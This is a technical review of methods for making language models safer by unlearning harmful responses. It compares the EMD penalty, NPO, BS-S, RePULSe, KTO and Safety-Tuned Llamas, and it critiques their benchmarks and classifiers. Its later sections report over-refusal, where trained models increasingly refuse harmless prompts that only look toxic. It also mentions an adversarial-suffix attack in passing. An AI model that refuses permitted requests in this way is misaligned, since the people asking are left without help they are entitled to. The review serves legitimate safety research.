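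Distinguishable Deletion, an ICML 2026 method, makes a case against suppressing particular token sequences and works with an energy score instead. In machine learning, the energy of an input is usually

$$E = -\log \sum_{x \in V} e^{z_x},$$

the negative logarithm of the denominator in the softmax. Adding 1 to every logit lowers this energy by 1 and leaves every probability as it was. An energy of this kind can therefore mark a prompt as belonging to a forgotten subject, but it doesn't determine what the model writes in reply. The lock example illustrates the objection to targeting sequences, since "Take a pin" can survive the removal of "Use a pin".

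### The methods side by side

In the table, "below only" means that the loss has a minimum but no maximum. The minimum is enough to prevent the runaway training seen with gradient ascent.

| Method | Distributions compared | Bounded? | Uses token meaning? | Needs a target response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMD penalty | Pushes the model away from a one-hot harmful token | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Forgetting Only What Matters* | Pushes the model away from its frozen original | Not with plain KL | No | No |
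| FLAT | Template answers and forget answers, through two average probabilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| JensUn, JensUn++ | Pulls the model towards one-hot refusal tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| UNDIAL | Pulls the model towards an edited copy of its frozen original | Below only | No | No |
| Unilogit | Pulls the model towards an edited copy of itself | Yes | No | No |
| SHRED | Pulls the model towards its frozen original, edited at selected positions | Below only | No | No |
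| PDU | Pulls the model towards the uniform distribution | Below only | No | No |

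## Why train on the model's own harmful generations?

An unlearning loss acts only on the examples in its forget set, so someone has to obtain harmful responses before training starts. People or another model can write these responses, but Lu and colleagues generate them with a copy of the model they want to make safe.

### Collecting the responses

They first fine-tune a copy of the base model on an existing set of ordinary instructions, such as Alpaca. A model trained this way readily answers toxic prompts. They then give this model prompts from public collections, both human-written and automatically generated, and run its responses through OpenAI's moderation API, a classifier that labels text as harmful or not. They keep 1,000 flagged responses as the forget set.

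Existing preference datasets would not have worked as well. They pair a preferred response with a rejected one, but the rejected response may be safe and simply worse than the preferred one.

The main attraction of training on the model's own harmful generations is that it needs less outside help. Safety-Tuned Llamas, the closest earlier method, fine-tunes a model on safe responses to toxic prompts, and its developers got those responses from a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That only works if someone else has already built a safe model to copy. Lu and colleagues don't need written refusals or a stronger model to write them. They still need outside help in the form of the moderation classifier, which is itself a product of someone's safety training.

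The penalty can also target only the kinds of harm that the classifier detects, because examples of any other kind never enter the forget set. Lu and colleagues use the same classifier to count harmful responses after training, so that count would miss the same kinds of harm. They also score responses with a second classifier, based on DeBERTa, which is a partial check.

The forget set is also limited because it contains only one response per prompt, although the model could have written many, and because it stays fixed while the model changes.

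### Why the responses should fit the model

Low cost doesn't explain why a model's own responses should work better than harmful text from elsewhere. The reason is in the gradients. Suppose that at some position the token $k$ makes up a share $R(k)$ of the forget set. Averaged over the set, gradient ascent then changes the logit of $k$ at the rate

$$Q(k) - R(k).$$

In the lock example, the model gives "Use" a probability of 0.665, "Take" 0.245 and "Sorry" 0.090. Suppose another model wrote the forget set and opened 90% of its responses with "Take" and 10% with "Use". The push on "Use" is then 0.665 − 0.1 = +0.565, so training promotes the harmful opening that is already most likely. If the model generates the harmful responses itself, 73.1% of them open with "Use" and 26.9% with "Take", matching the model's relative probabilities for the two words. The pushes are then −0.066 on "Use", −0.024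 on "Take" and +0.090 on "Sorry".

This holds for whole responses too. Let $H$ be the set of all harmful responses to a prompt $p$. If $y$ is a sample from the current model, kept only when it is harmful, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y \mid p)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \sum_{y' \in H} Q_\theta(y' \mid p).$$

Gradient ascent on the model's own harmful generations lowers the total probability of harmful responses, and moving probability from one harmful response to another does not improve the loss. This gives a likelihood-based loss some of the advantage of a distribution-level penalty, but only while the samples come from the current model and the classifier detects every response in $H$.

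The EMD penalty depends on fit as well. In the earlier example about getting money quickly, the model preferred "steal", and the penalty worked well when "steal" was the recorded token. If the forget set records "rob" instead, the pushes on the logits are:

| Token | Probability | Gradient ascent | Exact EMD | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "steal" | 0.60 | +0.600 | +0.008 | +0.102 |
| "rob" | 0.20 | −0.800 | −0.038 | −0.032 |
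| "sorry" | 0.15 | +0.150 | +0.019 | −0.052 |
| "tree" | 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.010 | −0.017 |

The mismatch does little harm under the exact EMD, which barely moves "steal" and favours "sorry". It does more harm under the surrogate that Lu and colleagues train on, because the surrogate's reward for concentrated probability now favours "steal". When "steal" and "rob" are instead recorded in the model's own ratio of three to one, the surrogate pushes in the desired direction, with an average of about −0.11 on "steal" and +0.07 on "sorry".

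In the experiments, the responses only approximately match the penalized model's own outputs, because the instruction-tuned copy generated them and the penalty applies to a model that starts as the base model.

### When the forget set doesn't match the model

The clearest measurements of poor fit come from work on private facts rather than harmful responses. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) studied people who ask a developer to delete their information without knowing what the model has learnt about them. Such a request can omit facts the model has learnt and include facts it never learnt.

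They reproduced both errors with TOFU's invented authors. For each of 20 authors, they taught a model ten facts and asked it to forget five of them. In a second run, the request also covered five facts that the model had never seen. The table gives the average token probability of the correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent:

| Forget set | Learnt facts in the request | Learnt facts left out | Facts about other authors |
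|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learnt facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Learnt and never-learnt facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the model forgot the omitted facts little more than it forgot facts about unrelated authors. Kim and colleagues conclude that the decline came from general damage to the model, not from forgetting that spread from one fact about a person to another. Adding facts the model had never learnt barely improved forgetting but cut the probability of unrelated facts from 0.658 to 0.412.

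They attribute these failures to the choice of targets, not the optimisation method. The second failure probably depends on both. Answers the model never learnt consist of unlikely tokens, and gradient ascent and early NPO push hardest on those tokens. A token-level unlikelihood penalty would have little effect on them.

Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, which builds the forget set from the model's own output. It repeatedly questions the model about a person, splits the answers into single claims, and keeps those the model repeats consistently, even if they are false. They report that this preserves a model's usefulness better than other ways of building a forget set without the original training data.

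Unlearning a harmful response that the model would never write is like unlearning a fact it never learnt. Sampling from the model mostly avoids such responses, but 1,000 samples can still miss a kind of harm that the model rarely produces.

### Paraphrases as part of the forget set

A forget set may contain one wording of an answer but omit several others that the model can produce. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from TOFU, in which a model had to forget that an invented author writes in English "to reach a global audience". After NPO, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.06, but when asked the question, it replied, "She mainly writes in English."

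To check whether this was typical, they collected varied answers from the original model, sorted them into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the last 40%, and tracked each group's probability during unlearning. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most likely group more probable as they suppressed the recorded answer. The group's probability stayed high under NPO, but under gradient ascent it later collapsed along with everything else.

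This is good evidence that probability moves to answers the model already favoured. The evidence that these answers mean the same thing is weaker. It comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the similarity of answers from 0 to 5 under instructions that defined 5 as both successful unlearning and identical meaning. Li and colleagues treat high scores as failure when they analyse NPO and as success when they evaluate their own methods. Unless they inverted one set of scores, the two readings can't both be right.

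They propose two remedies, which treat the model's most confident outputs, its "beliefs", as further things to forget. BS-T works on tokens. At each position it takes the model's $k$ most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calls the result $B$. It then replaces the one-hot recorded token $y_t$ with a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \sum_t \sum_{x \in V} R_t(x) \log Q_\theta(x), \qquad R_t = \lambda B_t + (1 - \lambda)\,\delta_{y_t},$$

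where training treats $B_t$ as a constant and $\lambda$ sets how much the alternatives count. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and "Use" as the recorded token, the pushes in the lock example are:

| Token | Gradient ascent | BS-T, top two tokens | BS-T, all three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use" | −0.335 | −0.200 | −0.167 |
| "Take" | +0.245 | +0.110 | +0.122 |
| "Sorry" | +0.090 | +0.090 | +0.045 |

Here BS-T only slows the rise of the alternatives, although Li and colleagues describe it as suppressing them. If the top $k$ tokens together hold probability $S$, the push on an alternative among them is $Q(x)(1 - \lambda/S)$, which is negative only when $\lambda$ exceeds $S$. Li and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 0.6 and of $k$ from 5 to 50, and the top fifty tokens usually hold far more than 60% of the probability. When the top $k$ tokens hold nearly all of it, BS-T is equivalent to gradient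 ascent at reduced strength, as in the last column. The most likely answers still steadily lost probability when Li and colleagues trained with BS-T. This may be because the model was less certain at some positions, or because of how updates to shared weights affect similar tokens.

BS-S works on whole responses. It samples between one and five answers to each forget question and adds them to the forget set, so a paraphrase becomes a target in its own right. Li and colleagues found that BS-S usually did better than BS-T. The table shows their results on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 0.25:

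| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| BS-T | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

BS-S improves on NPO mostly by retaining more knowledge, and RMU does about as well as BS-S. On TOFU, the paper combines forgetting and usefulness into one score. For Llama 3.1 8B, BS-S scored 0.60 and NPO 0.53 when the model had to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, but 0.64 and 0.63 at 10%. The improvement is very small at 10%, the same setting where the paper's judge rated NPO poorly. The paper argues that standard scores miss paraphrases. That may be true, but it would also make these scores weak evidence that BS-S fixes the problem.

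On MUSE-Books, which tests forgetting of the Harry Potter novels, BS-S reduced the scores for reproducing the text and for knowledge of it to zero. A model retrained without the books scored 0.145 and 0.303, so BS-S went further than necessary. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, came closer to the retrained model on both scores and retained far more of the knowledge it was meant to keep (0.601, against 0.385 for BS-S).

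BS-S can also damage the model's text. When asked which language the invented author writes in, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with BS-S ended its answer with "agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". The BS-T model fluently answered "the Taiwanese dialect".

### Fixed or refreshed samples

The forget set in Lu and colleagues' method never changes. Li and colleagues describe both a fixed version of BS-S and one that draws new samples during training. They use the refreshed version in their experiments, but their theoretical analysis covers only the fixed one.

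Resampling from the model during training reveals paraphrases that become likely only after training has suppressed the original wording. These samples need to be filtered so that only harmful responses are penalized. Without a filter, lowering their likelihood by gradient ascent adds noise but doesn't move the model in any direction on average, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y \mid p)$ over the model's own samples is exactly zero. This follows from the fact that the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

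BS-S chooses which outputs to penalise by sampling at an adjustable temperature, and a temperature below 1 favours the model's most confident answers. Penalising those answers makes sense for a forget question, where the confident answer usually contains the fact to be forgotten. For a toxic prompt, the most confident answer may be harmful early in training but a refusal later, and BS-S would then suppress the refusal. To apply the method to harmful responses with samples redrawn during training, a developer would have to run a classifier throughout to separate harmful responses from refusals.

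Harmful responses also become harder to sample as training succeeds. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 100 samples contains one only about 1% of the time, so the classifier usually has nothing to flag.

### Searching for rare harmful outputs

RePULSe, from Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trains a second model to find them. A reward model gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, with low scores for bad responses. The method aims to sample from the distribution

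$$\sigma(y \mid p) \propto Q_\theta(y \mid p)\, e^{-c\, r(y)},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This favours responses that are both bad and reasonably likely under the current model. Nobody can sample from $\sigma$ directly, so each training step approximates it:

1. The main model writes responses to a prompt. A standard reinforcement learning update makes those with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.
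2. The second model, called the proposal, writes its own responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to the same prompt.
3. Each of these gets a weight proportional to $Q_\theta(y_i \mid p)\, e^{-c\, r(y_i)} / G(y_i \mid p)$, where $G$ is the proposal's distribution. The weights are scaled to add up to 1. Dividing by $G$ corrects for how often the proposal writes each response.
4. Gradient ascent lowers the main model's log-probability of these responses, in proportion to their weights.
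5. The proposal trains to match $\sigma$ more closely, using the KL divergence from $\sigma$ to $G$. This order penalises the proposal heavily if it misses a kind of bad response.

Because $\sigma$ depends on the main model, the target changes as that model improves. In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues found that a target based only on the original model performed worse, which is modest evidence that refreshed samples work better than fixed ones. They treat the loss in step 4 as replaceable, so an EMD penalty could be used instead.

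The RePULSe paper compared its method with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and RLOO, and with a version of RLOO that penalizes low rewards more heavily. Another baseline used the main model as its own proposal. Each method got the same number of samples. Since RePULSe needs samples from two models, it made half as many updates to the main one.

The first test used DistilGPT2, a small model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and outputs of at most two tokens. This made it possible to calculate the exact probability of an output containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly lowered that probability and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much smaller value. Average reward was almost the same for all methods.

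The larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial, with outputs of up to 20 tokens for SmolLM-135M and 100 for Llama 3.2 1B. Zhao and colleagues chose a reward threshold by reading examples and counted any output below it as bad. On new prompts, RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs, though for the smaller model only where bad outputs were already rare. It also seemed more resistant to an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, but this test used only ten prompts. As with the moderation classifier, the same reward model provided the scores for both training and evaluation, so these tests can't reveal harms that it fails to detect.

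Gradient ascent and reward maximisation can both produce degenerate text, so fluency depends largely on a KL term, which penalises drift from the original model. Zhao and colleagues used this penalty in their larger tests. Their measure of average performance combines reward with the penalty, so it doesn't isolate fluency. The main toy test had no KL term, but two tokens are too few to show whether text remains fluent. RePULSe still did better than the RLOO baselines in a toy run with the term.

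The strength of the KL penalty also affects how RePULSe compares with the baselines. The experiments used strong penalties so that training would nearly converge on limited hardware. With weaker penalties, RePULSe trained for two passes through the data could beat baselines trained for two, but it fell far behind those trained for four. The paper predicts that RePULSe would win with enough training, but this remains to be shown for larger models. A capable proposal model would also be dangerous if it leaked, since it is built to write bad responses.

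### Using the model's own samples as the alternative

A model's samples can also serve as the preferred responses in a comparison. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (2024) contrasts them with responses that people labelled as bad. Like DiPO, it restores the preferred response that NPO leaves out. But the model's samples must be less harmful on average than the labelled responses, because if both came from the same distribution, the upward and downward pushes would cancel out at the start of training. The labelled responses may also fit the model poorly, since people collected them without regard to what the model would write.

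Partial Model Collapse works entirely by raising the likelihood of the model's own samples. It is named after model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses some of the variety in that output. The method uses this effect to remove an unwanted answer.

Selecting which samples to train on can make the process fast. Suppose that a model gives the unwanted answer 90% of the time, and that each round draws four samples and trains on one that avoids that answer, if any does. If the model learns the selected distribution exactly, the unwanted answer's share falls to $0.9^4$, or 66%, after one round, 19% after two and 0.1% after three. For harmful responses, this would mean training on the samples that a classifier passes, whereas Lu and colleagues penalise the ones it flags. Selection works only if the model sometimes responds safely. If 99.9% of its responses were harmful,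 the first round would lower that share only to 99.6%.

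## Does the distance penalty make models safer, and with how little data?

Lu and colleagues tested the EMD penalty on four base models: Llama 7b, Llama 13b, Mistral 7b and Llama 3.1 8b. They trained each model on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and up to 1,000 harmful responses from an instruction-tuned copy of the same model. With all 1,000 harmful responses, EMD and the likelihood-based NLCL both removed nearly every response that a classifier flags as harmful. With only 100 harmful responses, EMD did much better than NLCL on three of the four models.

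### The prompts and the scorers

The toxic prompts for the test come from four benchmarks. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues put together three of them in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) to test an earlier way of making fine-tuned models safe. The fourth, HarmfulQ, comes from *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022), a paper on bias and toxicity in step-by-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Content |
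|---|---|---|
| I-Malicious | 100 | Instructions to help with harmful or illegal acts, written by GPT-3 and edited by hand |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Instructions to write hateful text, adapted from an expert-annotated collection |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Instructions to defend offensive or false claims on topics such as immigration and vaccination |
| HarmfulQ | 200 | Questions such as "How do I terrorize someone?", written by an OpenAI model |

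These add up to 518, the total that Lu and colleagues report. Bianchi and colleagues also have a set of 100 harmful questions that once had almost the same name as HarmfulQ, but using it instead would give a total of 418. This is reassuring because the smaller set could have put training prompts into the test. Its questions come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of rated dialogues that Lu and colleagues name in their conference slides as the source of their toxic training prompts.

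Two programs scored how harmful the responses were. One, a small DeBERTa language model, gives a score from 0 to 5. Its scores don't reach zero even for safe text, and averaged about 0.3 when most responses were safe, so they can't sort responses into safe and unsafe. The other, OpenAI's moderation API, gives both a score and a yes-or-no tag, and the counts of harmful responses below presumably use that tag.

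### With 1,000 harmful responses, the penalties tie

The moderation API tagged every response from Llama 7b as safe after 500 training steps with either the EMD or the NLCL penalty. At 96 examples per step, 500 steps is about 2.3 passes through the data, so each harmful response appeared in training only two or three times. The DeBERTa scores also fell during training, and the other three models showed similar trends.

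In the final count, EMD left 7 flagged responses out of 2,072 across the four models, and NLCL left 2. The difference is too small to favour NLCL, but with this much data, EMD's measure of token similarity brought no visible gain in safety.

Lu and colleagues also trained the models with KTO, which did not make any of them comparably safe. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed this method to learn from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas DPO needs pairs. Here the ordinary examples counted as desirable and the harmful responses as undesirable. Up to a constant, the loss for an undesirable response is

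$$-w\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - \log r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the same ratio as in NPO, the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a frozen reference. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models, and $w$ is a weight that Lu and colleagues tuned. For a desirable response, the sign inside the bracket flips. The loss flattens out once a harmful response has become much less likely than it was under the reference.

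The reference model in this experiment was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues attribute KTO's poor general answers to this, because a response can be better than such a model's without being good. It may have hurt safety too, though they don't test this. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that developers can skip supervised fine-tuning before KTO without losing quality, but only when the pre-trained model is good enough.

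KTO looks better when it starts from a fine-tuned model. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) studied safety in Singlish, the English of Singapore. Fine-tuning alone cut the toxicity rate on one general benchmark from 19.5% to 9.8%, and the paper reports that applying KTO or DPO afterwards complemented it. The training data also included safe examples. The failure that Lu and colleagues report is therefore evidence against running KTO directly on a base model with no good answers to toxic prompts to learn from, but it is little evidence about KTO used in the normal way.

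### With 100, EMD pulls ahead on three models

The data-efficiency test repeats the training with 500, 300 and 100 harmful responses. The table gives the number of flagged responses out of 518, totaled across the four benchmarks. It includes Bianchi and colleagues' method, Safety-Tuned Llamas (STL), which trains on safe answers to toxic prompts instead of harmful answers.

| Model | Method | 1,000 examples | 500 | 300 | 100 |
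|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7b | EMD | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| | NLCL | 0 | 13 | 12 | 55 |
| | STL | 14 | 27 | 50 | 80 |
| Llama 13b | EMD | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| | NLCL | 2 | 2 | 1 | 74 |
| | STL | 5 | 9 | 16 | 75 |
| Mistral 7b | EMD | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| | NLCL | 0 | 2 | 9 | 62 |
| | STL | 1 | 1 | 15 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | EMD | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| | NLCL | 0 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| | STL | 1 | 9 | 27 | 88 |

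The claim that 0.5% is enough comes from training with 100 harmful responses and 20,000 ordinary examples. With that amount of harmful data, the moderation API flagged 1–2% of responses from models trained with EMD and 3–14% from models trained with NLCL.

Calling EMD "more data-efficient" overstates its advantage. With 300 or 500 examples, EMD and NLCL are about equal on every model except Llama 7b. On the other models, NLCL evidently needs between 100 and 300 examples, and EMD needs 100 or fewer (nobody has reported results with fewer). On Llama 3.1 8b, the newest of the four, training with 100 examples left 10 flagged responses with EMD and 16 with NLCL, a gap that chance could easily produce. Lu and colleagues nonetheless write that NLCL fails with 100 examples on this model as well. STL left 88 flagged responses on it, so the model isn't simply easy to make safe.

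Badly chosen penalty weights don't seem to explain the gap on Llama 13b or Mistral 7b. Lu and colleagues picked the weight $\lambda$ by grid search for every model, penalty and number of examples. Multiplying $\lambda$ by the number of harmful responses gives a rough measure of the penalty's total strength. When the number of examples fell from 1,000 to 100, NLCL's strength stayed at 5,500 on Llama 13b and rose from 2,400 to 2,500 on Mistral 7b, yet NLCL still left more than ten times as many flagged responses as EMD on both models. On Llama 7b, NLCL's strength fell from 3,800 to 2,000 while EMD's rose slightly, so a weaker penalty may explain part of the difference there.

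Lu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by grid search but don't describe a separate set of prompts for doing so. If they used the 518 test prompts, all the counts for EMD and NLCL are somewhat too low, and the comparison with STL, which has no $\lambda$, is biased towards EMD and NLCL.

They also report only one count per setting, with no repeats on a different hundred responses. With a forget set that small, a lucky draw could change the count a lot. But each model had its own harmful responses, and the gap appeared on three of the models, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

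Most of the gap between NLCL and EMD comes from I-CoNa, which has about a third of the prompts but accounts for 147 of the 207 flagged responses that NLCL left at 100 examples. Llama 13b is the exception, because NLCL also did much worse than EMD on prompts outside I-CoNa, with 34 flagged responses against 5. For the other models, the gap is mostly in hateful text.

Using 200 fewer examples saves little, because the model writes the harmful responses itself and a classifier sorts them. The result is more interesting as a sign of generalisation. A hundred responses cover fewer kinds of harm than a thousand, so a loss that still works with a hundred must affect many responses outside the training data. The reason may be token similarity, or that EMD penalises each token separately, but this experiment doesn't show which.

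### Harmful examples or safe ones?

Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and answer them safely, mostly with refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. They conclude that 3% safety examples, or a few hundred, are enough.

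Lu and colleagues compare their 0.5% with this 3%, but Bianchi and colleagues used a different standard of success and never presented 3% as a minimum. The counts in the table are a better comparison, because Lu and colleagues trained STL themselves with the same numbers of examples as EMD. With 1,000 examples, STL comes close to EMD on every model but Llama 7b. With 100, it leaves between 75 and 88 flagged responses, compared with 5 to 10 for EMD.

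That is a large difference, and it runs against the intuition that a good answer teaches more than a bad one.

But this version of STL may be weaker than the original. In describing their over-refusal test, Lu and colleagues say they gave STL their own toxic prompts and replaced the harmful responses with safe ones. They don't mention rewriting questions as instructions, and many HH-RLHF prompts are questions. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the models complied with harmful instructions more often.

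The benchmark results fit this explanation but don't prove it. With 100 examples, STL did well on the questions in HarmfulQ, where the API flagged 16 of 800 responses across the four models. On I-CoNa, which consists of instructions, the API flagged 266 of 712. A classifier that detects hateful language more readily than dangerous advice would produce the same pattern. If the training prompts were mostly questions, EMD learnt from the same prompts and did not have this difficulty with instructions, which counts in its favour. It would still be fairer to compare EMD with STL as its inventors ran it.

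### What the classifiers can miss

The same moderation API selected the harmful responses for training and scored the trained models, so harmful text it misses is left out of the training data and also goes uncounted in the evaluation. This matters more for comparing the penalties with STL than for comparing them with each other. EMD and NLCL used the same flagged responses for training, so the shared classifier gives neither an obvious advantage, whereas STL used refusals instead of text that the API flags.

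The API probably has blind spots. Its main categories, according to Bianchi and colleagues, are hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A calm explanation of how to commit tax fraud fits none of them well. Bianchi and colleagues used the same API, after trying several others, and describe its results as only an approximate estimate of harm. They also read the first 50 responses that Llama 7b gave to I-Malicious after training on Alpaca alone, and judged 44 of them unsafe. Lu and colleagues don't report reading any responses by hand, so we don't know how many of the unflagged ones a person would call unsafe.

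A classifier can also err in a method's favour by rating nonsense as safe, as one did in the gradient-ascent experiments of Yao and colleagues. The DeBERTa scorer does not prevent this if it is the one that Bianchi and colleagues trained. Its training data consisted only of attempts to provoke harm, and it learnt to mistake helpfulness for harm, giving bad scores to good answers to innocent questions. It would therefore tend to rate useless answers as safe. When Bianchi and colleagues retrained it with 2,000 helpful examples labelled harmless, the fault disappeared and the ranking of their models stayed the same.

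Models trained with EMD may respond to toxic prompts with nonsense, because the penalty by itself favours unrelated tokens and the training data contain no refusals. However, the models increasingly refused harmless prompts that merely look toxic as training continued, which is some indirect evidence that they had learnt to refuse rather than produce nonsense. Lu and colleagues don't report what share of the responses to the 518 toxic prompts were refusals, harmless answers or gibberish. A low count of flagged responses therefore supports the claim that flagged content became rare, but doesn't establish that the models answered sensibly.

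OR-Bench-Toxic provides a broader test, with 655 toxic prompts of ten types. After training with EMD on 1,000 harmful responses, Llama 7b gave 1 harmful response and Llama 13b gave 5. With 2.5 times as much data of both kinds, the counts fell to 0 and 2. These rates are all very low, but the improvement from extra data is too small to mean much. The test doesn't include NLCL or STL. Its prompts may also overlap with the training data, because the paper cites the OR-Bench project as one place to find toxic prompts, though the slides mention only HH-RLHF.

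### The comparisons nobody has run

The experiments include neither gradient ascent nor NPO, although Yao and colleagues had already used gradient ascent on harmful responses. Their harmful rates of 1–7% come from other models, prompts and classifiers, so comparing them with the counts above would be misleading. Leaving out both methods hardly matters at 1,000 examples, where NLCL already leaves almost nothing to improve, but it matters a great deal at 100. EMD's lead there is over a single likelihood-based loss, which Lu and colleagues designed themselves, and NPO or a token-level unlikelihood penalty might have closed the gap.

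No known later work has independently replicated these experiments or compared the EMD penalty with other unlearning losses on harmful responses. All the evidence for the penalty's data efficiency comes from one paper and four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

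## What does the penalty cost in response quality, capability and over-refusal?

Training a model away from harmful responses can damage it in at least four ways. Its answers to ordinary prompts may get worse, or it may lose knowledge and reasoning. It may respond to toxic prompts with nonsense, as models did after gradient ascent. It may also refuse harmless prompts that only look toxic, a fault known as over-refusal. A good result on one of these says little about the other three, so each needs its own measure:

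| Possible loss | A suitable measure | Results for the EMD penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of ordinary answers | AlpacaEval: how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer | Scores for all four models |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Scores on three tests |
| Sensible responses to toxic prompts | Share of responses that are coherent, whether or not they refuse | None |
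| Willingness to answer harmless prompts that look toxic | Refusal rate on the 250 such prompts in the XSTest benchmark | Curves without figures |

### Ordinary answers

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which include maths, conversation, ethics and factual questions. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare each model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o mini chose the tested model's answer. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same base models on the same 20,000 Alpaca examples, without harmful responses or a penalty.

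| Model | Plain fine-tuning | EMD | NLCL | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7b | 56.1 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 13b | 62.0 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| Mistral 7b | 69.8 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 72.1 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 61.5 |

EMD scores highest on all four models, but it leads plain fine-tuning by at most 1.3 points. With 805 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so any one of these leads could be due to chance. Together, the four results make it unlikely that the penalty lowers the score by more than a point or two.

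Lu and colleagues also write that EMD outperforms NLCL by around 2%. The average gap is 2.3 points, or about two standard errors. They report no repeated training runs, so the gap could still partly reflect random variation in training.

All these scores come from models trained with 1,000 harmful responses. The claim about data efficiency rests on models trained with 100, and Lu and colleagues don't report answer quality for those. Quality plausibly held up in those models too, since the larger penalty weight kept the penalty's total strength about the same, but nobody has shown that 100 responses can make a model safe without hurting its ordinary answers.

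Training on 2.5 times as much of both kinds of data changed the AlpacaEval score of each of the two older Llama models by less than 0.2 points.

### Knowledge and reasoning

The capability tests are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers after plain fine-tuning, NLCL and EMD, in that order:

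| Model | BoolQ | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7b | 78.3 / 78.4 / 78.8 | 77.1 / 79.3 / 79.2 | 32.0 / 35.2 / 34.8 |
| Llama 13b | 80.6 / 80.9 / 80.4 | 75.5 / 79.3 / 79.3 | 35.6 / 34.0 / 33.4 |
| Mistral 7b | 84.3 / 84.9 / 84.3 | 77.3 / 81.2 / 80.9 | 34.0 / 33.8 / 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 82.9 / 83.3 / 82.9 | 80.3 / 80.1 / 80.4 | 35.0 / 35.2 / 35.2 |

On BoolQ, EMD scores within half a point of plain fine-tuning. Its OpenBookQA scores rise on some models and fall on others, by amounts that chance could explain in a test of 500 questions.

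On PIQA, EMD unexpectedly scores 2 to 4 points higher than plain fine-tuning for three of the models. NLCL shows almost the same gains, so the distance measure can't be responsible. Llama 13b also scores lower than the smaller Llama 7b after plain fine-tuning, which suggests a problem with the baseline rather than a benefit from either penalty.

These tests show no sign of lost capability, but they would miss a lot of damage because they only compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed choices, without having it write anything. KTO, for example, left Llama 7b 21 points below plain fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, but only 3 points below it on BoolQ and 3 points above it on OpenBookQA.

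### What the models say to toxic prompts

Lu and colleagues don't quote any responses to their 518 toxic prompts, so readers can't see what the models write instead of harmful text.

Refusals are a reasonable guess. The base models' pre-training text must include many people declining requests, so the models could already produce an opening like "Sorry" before fine-tuning. The Alpaca examples may also include refusals, since their answers came from text-davinci-003, which could have declined a few of the instructions. Lu and colleagues don't describe searching the data for refusals, and even a handful among the 20,000 examples would give the model a pattern to follow.

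The rise in over-refusal during training also suggests this, but the paper doesn't explain how refusals were counted. If any failure to answer counted as a refusal, the total would include gibberish. Reading a hundred responses and sorting them into refusals, harmless answers and nonsense could settle the question.

### Over-refusal without refusals in the data

A typical prompt that triggers over-refusal is "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Earlier work attributed over-refusal to the refusals in safety training data. A model that has seen many toxic prompts followed by refusals may start refusing anything similar. The EMD and NLCL penalties use harmful responses instead of refusals, so Lu and colleagues hoped these penalties might avoid the problem.

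The researchers tested over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look toxic and 200 toxic ones. They trained all four models with EMD and NLCL and compared them with STL, which trains on safe answers instead. For each model, they plotted over-refusal against safety at several stages of training.

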